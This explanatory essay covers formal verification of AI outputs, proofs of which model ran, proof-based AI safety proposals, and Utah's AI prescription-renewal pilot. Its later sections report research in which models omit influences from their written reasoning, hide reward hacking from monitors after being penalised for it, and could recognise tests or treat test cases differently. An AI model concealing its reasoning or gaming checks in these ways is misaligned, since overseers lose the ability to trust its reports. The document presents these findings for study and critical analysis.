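Rules written for people can also be precise enough for formal verification. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that researchers in France have used it to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which became generally available in August 2025, apply formal verification to a chatbot's answers.

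Suppose a shop's policy says that customers can have their money back if they return an item within 30 days of purchase and have the receipt. The check works in several steps:

1. A language model reads the policy and extracts variables and rules. Here the variables are the number of days since purchase, d, whether the customer has the receipt, R, and whether a refund is due, F. The rule is that F is true exactly when d ≤ 30 and R is true.
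2. Someone who knows the policy reviews the rules and tries them on examples.
3. A customer writes, "I bought this kettle 20 days ago and have the receipt. Can I return it for a refund?" The chatbot answers yes.
4. Language models translate the exchange into the same variables. The question supplies the facts d = 20 and R = true, and the answer supplies the claim F = true.
5. A solver checks whether the claim follows from the facts and the rule.

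The solver checks the answer by looking for a case in which the facts and the rule hold but the claim is false. No such case exists here, so the answer is valid. If the customer had bought the kettle 40 days ago, the claim could not be true, and the answer would be invalid. If she had not mentioned a receipt, the claim could be true or false, and the chatbot should ask whether she has one before promising a refund.

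Logic guarantees only the last step. Suppose the customer instead writes, "The kettle arrived 20 days ago and I have the receipt", but she ordered it 35 days ago. If the translator records 20 as the number of days since purchase, the solver correctly proves that she is due a refund, and the shop has promised money that its policy does not allow. An error in the first step would be worse, because it would affect every customer until someone noticed it.

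Amazon has the exchange translated more than once and compares the results. This should catch many careless mistakes, as a second checker does in Lean. It is less useful when the wording is misleading, because every translation may then contain the same mistake.

Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", which is a best case, and a shop would need to know what the percentage measures. If a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong, a check that wrongly approves 1% of the wrong answers lets one through. If instead the check approves 900 answers and 1% of those are wrong, nine get through. In a 2025 paper on the method, Amazon researchers report "soundness" above 99% and describe this as a near-zero false positive rate. That is encouraging for a business that mainly wants to avoid approving wrong answers, but a check could also achieve it by approving very few answers. The shop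 should therefore use its own policy and customers' questions to measure how many correct answers the check fails to approve.

Better translators will help, but no method can guarantee a faithful translation of every text. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. Their theorem concerns the worst case, so a short returns policy may still be translatable. A company can also rewrite an ambiguous policy, which may be the most useful result of trying to formalise it.

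Koomullil explicitly separates what is verified from what is not in a system for analysing patents. An AI scores how well a product matches each element of a patent claim, and Lean verifies the calculation that combines the scores. Koomullil compares the verified part to a calculator, which guarantees the arithmetic but not the figures someone types in. The demonstration used an invented patent claim, so it does not show how accurate the AI's scores would be in a real dispute.

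### Proving which model gave an answer

A customer who sends data to a model on another company's computers usually cannot tell which model produced the result. The provider might have substituted a cheaper one, or updated the model without saying so. Cryptography can rule this out:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. The code does not reveal the weights, but the provider cannot later find different weights that match it.
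2. For each request, the provider runs the model and constructs a proof that the committed weights turn this input into this output.
3. The customer checks the proof, which takes far less work than running the model.

If the proof reveals nothing else about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

Matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the work in a large neural network, shows why checking can take so little computation. Suppose the provider says that multiplying two n-by-n matrices A and B gives C. Repeating the calculation by the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications. The customer can instead choose a list r of n random numbers and test whether A(Br) = Cr, which takes 3n² multiplications. For n = 4,096, that is about 50 million instead of 69 billion.

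A wrong C will almost certainly fail this test. If C is wrong, at least one row of AB − C contains a nonzero entry. The test misses the error only if the random number multiplied by that entry exactly cancels the rest of the row, and only one value of that random number does so. If the customer works with remainders after division by a large prime p, and picks each random number from the p possible remainders, the chance of missing the error is at most 1/p. Practical proof systems use more elaborate versions of this idea, which also hide the weights.

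The provider does most of the computing. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could produce a proof for one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, whereas a modern graphics processor can do the run in about a second. The proof was smaller than 200 kB. In 2025 another team's system, zkGPT, took less than 25 seconds to produce a proof for GPT-2, a model about a hundredth of that size. Many early users have been blockchain projects, whose programs cannot run a large model but can check a short proof that someone else did.

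A proof of inference could show whether a clinic had used the version of a screening model that regulators authorised, but not whether the result was right. Epic's first sepsis model missed two-thirds of the cases at the University of Michigan, and a proof of inference for it would still have been valid. Such a proof would also fail to expose a lender whose program detects artificial test records and treats them more fairly than real applicants, because that behaviour would be part of the model the lender had committed to.

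### Extending proof to powerful AI

Some researchers want to apply the same approach to AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes three components. A world model predicts how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

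The server room that must stay below 27°C is a small example. Its world model consists of the maximum warming rate and the delay before full cooling takes effect, its specification is the temperature limit, and its proof is the calculation of when the trusted controller must take over. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to do the same for far more complicated systems, with AI helping to write the models and proofs.

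Their case for proof rests partly on the weakness of testing, since a capable AI may recognise a test and a single failure may be unacceptable. A proof that covers every permitted action does not depend on the AI's good behaviour. People also need not trust the AI that writes the proof if they can trust the checker.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world, where the dangers are. He argued that the threats people worry about most involve systems too complex to model, that nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough, and that a guarantee about a machine means little unless someone keeps inspecting the machine. He also doubted that AI would improve formal methods enough in time.

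His last point, that too few people can write proofs, looks much weaker after 2026, because AI agents have written proofs of millions of lines within days. His other objections largely stand. Alpöge's proof could succeed because experts had already agreed on a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but there is no comparable statement of what it means for an AI not to harm people.

One reply is that a world model can be cautious without being complete. The server room calculation needs only an upper limit on the warming rate, not the path of every air current. Another reply is that engineers can design the surroundings to make a proof easier, for example by letting an AI act only through a few controlled channels. They can also monitor whether the assumptions hold and shut the system down when one fails, although this requires a safe way to stop.

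The designers of a machine that makes DNA to order could prove that it never produces a sequence on a list of known dangerous ones, assuming that nobody tampers with the hardware. To prove that it never produces anything harmful, they would need a model that predicts the effects of any sequence on the human body, and nobody has one. The narrower guarantee is still useful, but it doesn't protect against an AI that can design a new pathogen.

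Dickson's objection is therefore strongest against promises of general safety. It is weaker against proofs about code, permissions and simple machines, which could still block some of the ways a powerful AI might do damage. It is much less clear how to specify safe behavior for an AI that acts mainly by advising people, since the harm then depends on what they believe and do.

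## Prescription renewals by a language model

In Utah, a chatbot interviews patients who need a prescription renewed and decides whether they should get the renewal. The company Doctronic built it on a language model, a large neural network that writes text one short piece at a time. Utah's agreement with Doctronic would eventually let the system send renewals to pharmacies without a doctor approving each one, but it had not reached that stage by the summer of 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors were still checking every case seven months into the partnership.

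The state and the company signed the agreement in October 2025. The pilot began that December, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. The state announced the pilot on January 6, 2026.

### From request to renewal

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed despite its title, lists 192 drugs. Most treat long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, but the list also includes birth control and blood thinners. It leaves out controlled substances. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. A renewal goes through these steps:

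1. The patient opens a free account, and an outside company verifies her identity.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug, the dose and the name, and stops if the name is not hers.
3. The system looks her up in Surescripts, a network that supplies pharmacies' dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a doctor takes over.
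4. The system asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and recent laboratory tests.
5. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

A case also goes to a doctor if the answers conflict or suggest a complication, or if the patient or the pharmacist asks for one. The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases:

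| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later ones | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare describes a weaker second phase, in which the company checks only 10% of cases.

The original threshold for leaving phase one counted all drugs together, so the system could have passed it almost entirely on common blood pressure pills. The state has since tightened the threshold so that each group of drugs needs 250 filled prescriptions and the office's approval to move on, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is a clear improvement, although drugs within a group can still differ a lot in risk. The agreement sorts its list into nine classes, and the class for preventing blood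 clots contains both aspirin and the much riskier apixaban. If the state uses these classes as its groups, aspirin renewals could count towards moving apixaban out of phase one.

The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the state. The office's FAQ, which covers other pilots announced on October 5, still lists Doctronic among the refill pilots.

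### Who answers for a mistake

Utah has suspended enforcement of some licensing rules, but patients can still sue. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, Becker's Hospital Review reports. Every prescription also carries a licensed doctor's name, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy presents as a guarantee that someone is accountable. The office says the licensing standards for these doctors are unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the agreement, in which the state promises not to enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor who only lends their name to a renewal and has no contact with the patient.

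In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which asserted that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The office now bars companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injure patients.

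The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic has therefore not had to run a trial comparable to the 900-patient trial of the retinal screening system IDx-DR.

### How often the doctors agreed

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months, based on a small sample. If 1,000 patients asked for renewals, the reported percentages would work out as follows:

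- The system recommends 720 renewals. A doctor agrees with about 655 and wants more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 65.
- A second doctor looks at those 65 and approves about 43. That leaves 22 that neither doctor would renew on the information available.
- The system passes the remaining 280 cases to a doctor, who considers 193 of these referrals appropriate and 87 overcautious.

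The first doctor therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two doctors agreed with 97%. The 97% figure overstates agreement because only cases that the first doctor had questioned went to a second, so the extra review could only raise the rate. A second doctor might have questioned some of the 655 renewals that the first doctor agreed with.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the system never asked about a symptom, the physician would not know about it either, and the two would agree. The state has started an independent review, which will be more informative if its reviewers also contact some patients or see their full medical records.

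State officials told the medical board that doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other, according to the slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. That may not be very often. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of an AI assistant for clinicians, researchers measured how well doctors agreed on whether a case contained an error. They used kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

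κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The doctors' agreement had a kappa of 0.26, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two doctors each object to 10% of renewals. If they chose these at random, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. With a kappa of 0.26, they would agree on about 87%, but the second doctor would object to only a third of the renewals the first objected to.

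### Where the 99.2% comes from

Doctronic told the state that its system's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of cases. This figure comes from *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, a study of 500 urgent care visits by video or phone. Both of Doctronic's founders are among its authors. According to the company's proposal in the agreement, the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the same cases.

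The treatment plans therefore disagreed in about four cases and the diagnoses in about 95, so in at least 91 cases the researchers counted the plans as aligned even though the diagnoses differed. That can be reasonable, because doctors treat many minor illnesses the same way, but it makes the 99.2% agreement on treatment weak evidence that the system identified the illness correctly.

Urgent care also differs from renewing prescriptions. An urgent care patient usually arrives with a new complaint and describes it, whereas a renewal can become dangerous because of a slow change the patient has not noticed, such as failing kidneys.

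### What the sample can rule out

High agreement on ordinary cases is also easy to achieve. If one renewal request in 500 were dangerous to grant, a program that approved every request would agree with a perfect doctor 99.8% of the time. There would be a 61% chance that none of the first 250 patients made a dangerous request, so the system could complete the first phase without being tested on the cases that matter most.

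Even 250 independent renewals without a dangerous mistake would show only, by the rule of three, that such mistakes occur in fewer than about 1.2% of renewals, with 95% confidence. Completing the second phase without one would lower the limit to 0.24%, which is still 240 dangerous renewals in every 100,000. These limits apply to the average mix of patients and to one version of the system, but Doctronic plans to keep updating it.

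After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated its system's disagreements with doctors as posing "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. But a doctor had to authorise every renewal, so the absence of reported incidents reflects the doctors' work as well as the system's. Outside security testers found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse, although the office thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

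Phase three would be a poor way to discover rare errors. If the system made one dangerous mistake in every 1,000 renewals and handled 1,000 a month, doctors who reviewed 5% to 10% of them would find a mistake only once every 10 to 20 months. Pharmacists or injured patients might well notice first.

Testers could learn much more by writing dangerous cases on purpose. For example, a patient on a blood thinner might mention in passing that her stools have turned black, a possible sign of internal bleeding. If the system correctly refused 3,000 varied cases of this kind, its miss rate on similar cases would be below about 0.1%. Utah has moved partly in this direction with a newer pilot, in which the company Nolla Health will prescribe acne creams. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the pilot's phased review. According to the office's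 FAQ, two independent doctors must first approve each prescription, and the system can advance to the next phase only if it agrees with doctors at least 95% of the time and misses none of its mandatory stops across hundreds of cases.

### Missed doses against missed warnings

Supporters compare these risks with those of running out of medicine. The office's memorandum cites estimates that failing to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year, and that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. A new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while Doctronic can respond within minutes, at any hour, for $4.

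The office points out that under the usual process, busy clinics often approve renewals with little review of recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, based only on the pharmacy's records.

Many doctors are unconvinced. In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the pilot only after it started. The members argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps, and that patients who skip this review may stay on the wrong treatment for years. The American College of Physicians made a similar point in its own letter. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that if a patient mentions a headache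 or a rash while asking for a renewal, for example, a clinician has to work out whether the drug is causing it.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every decision. Their reply answers the objection only for phase one, and the board was mainly worried about what comes after it.

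The office conceded the doctors' strongest point, that a dispensing record shows which drugs a patient collected but not her blood pressure, kidney function or new diagnoses. Such information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. The office still decided against requiring Doctronic to obtain medical records, because this would exclude patients who have no regular doctor. It recommended that the company encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and ask those who decline why.

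It argued in part that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list does not fully support this. It includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the same memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant, and the office itself proposed a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug.

The argument that the service improves access is stronger for patients who would otherwise go without a needed medicine than for those who would otherwise have seen a doctor. Nobody has yet shown how many of Doctronic's patients belong to each group. The figure of 125,000 deaths covers every reason for missing doses, including cost and forgetfulness. The office reported in its three-month update that it had no robust evidence of benefits. It could start by asking patients how many days' supply they have left and what they would have done without the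 service.

### Whether written reasoning shows how the system decided

Doctronic promises to log every decision point, with "full traceability of the clinical reasoning process". A log of the questions, answers and records consulted would be very useful to an investigator. A language model can also write out its reasons, but it generates this text in the same way as any other text, not by recording the calculation inside the network, and the text may leave out something that influenced the decision.

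*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tests how often models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If the hint made a model switch to that answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so the models were not leaving it out to save space.

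Both models are now old, and they could have answered many of the questions without writing anything down. When a task is so hard that a model needs written steps to solve it, those steps probably reveal more about how it reached its answer. Prescription renewals are often not that hard. If a patient writes that her doctor "always renews this one", the system might approve the request because of that remark but write only about her blood pressure.

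Training can make the written reasoning less reliable. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google described a training run that accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning for shortcuts, which are ways to earn a good grade without doing the task properly. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A person who read only the reasoning would have greatly overestimated the model's improvement. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had found a similar effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating on coding tasks, it learned to hide its intent and kept cheating.

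Doctronic plans to have another language model review every conversation and to use feedback to improve the system. Training the system to avoid whatever the reviewing model flags could cause the same problem. The company can reduce this risk by using the reviews to find bad decisions, without rewarding or penalising how the system words its reasons.

The agreement's benchmarks cover approval rates, agreement with doctors, requests for a human, patient satisfaction and speed. None tests whether the system's written reasons are the real reasons for its decisions. Doctronic could test this on stored conversations by adding a medically irrelevant remark, running the system again and checking whether the decision changes and whether the reasons mention the remark. It could also change a medically relevant fact, such as a kidney result, to see whether the system responds.

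Until someone does this, a doctor can use the written reasons to check facts. If the system writes that a patient's last kidney test was normal, the doctor can look for the test. But she cannot conclude from a sensible explanation that the system will decide the next case on the same grounds.

### Which parts ordinary rules can guarantee

Nobody can currently prove that such a system will refuse every dangerous renewal. Language models typically have billions of weights, far more than today's verification tools can handle. A proof would also have to cover a long chain of runs instead of one, because each piece of text the model writes becomes part of its next input, along with any replies from the patient.

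The range of inputs is another obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 text pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 pieces. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs if someone can describe them exactly, as with the distances and angles between two aircraft. But nobody can exactly describe every message that reports internal bleeding. Such a message might include "black stools", "it looks like tar" or a misspelling of either.

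Many of the decisions around the conversation do not need a language model. An ordinary program could allow a renewal only if all of these conditions hold:

- The drug is on the approved list.
- The dose and schedule match the latest prescription.
- The supply is for 30, 60 or 90 days.
- The patient has not used up her permitted renewals and has seen a doctor recently enough.
- Any required laboratory result is on file, recent and within set limits.
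- A table of known interactions shows no serious conflict with her other medicines.

Engineers could prove that this program never lets through a drug that isn't on the list, whatever the patient types or the model replies. Access rules that block an AI agent's forbidden payments provide a similar guarantee.

The state's memorandum proposes several rules that would fit this design. Before each renewal of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the system would have to ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke-like emergency, new painkillers and planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The first supply would last 30 days, and the patient would need to see a doctor around day 90. Short courses of steroids could never be renewed automatically, and long-term prednisone would require a visit at day 60 and then every three months. The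 office also wanted to remove flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and has since removed both it and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills.

These rules can fail when the information they receive is incomplete or wrong. Ibuprofen can cause bleeding when combined with a blood thinner, but Surescripts will not show ibuprofen that a patient bought off the shelf, so the interaction table would miss it unless she mentioned it. If a language model converts her free-text answers into "yes" or "no", it can also mistranslate them, the same kind of error that affects logic checks on chatbots.

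Doctronic could avoid some of these errors by putting the most important questions on a fixed form with tick boxes. The conversation could then add reasons to call a doctor but not remove any that came from the form. A patient who ticked "unusual bleeding" would reach a doctor even if she later convinced the chatbot that it was nothing. If she left the box empty and mentioned the bleeding only in conversation, her safety would still depend on the language model detecting it.
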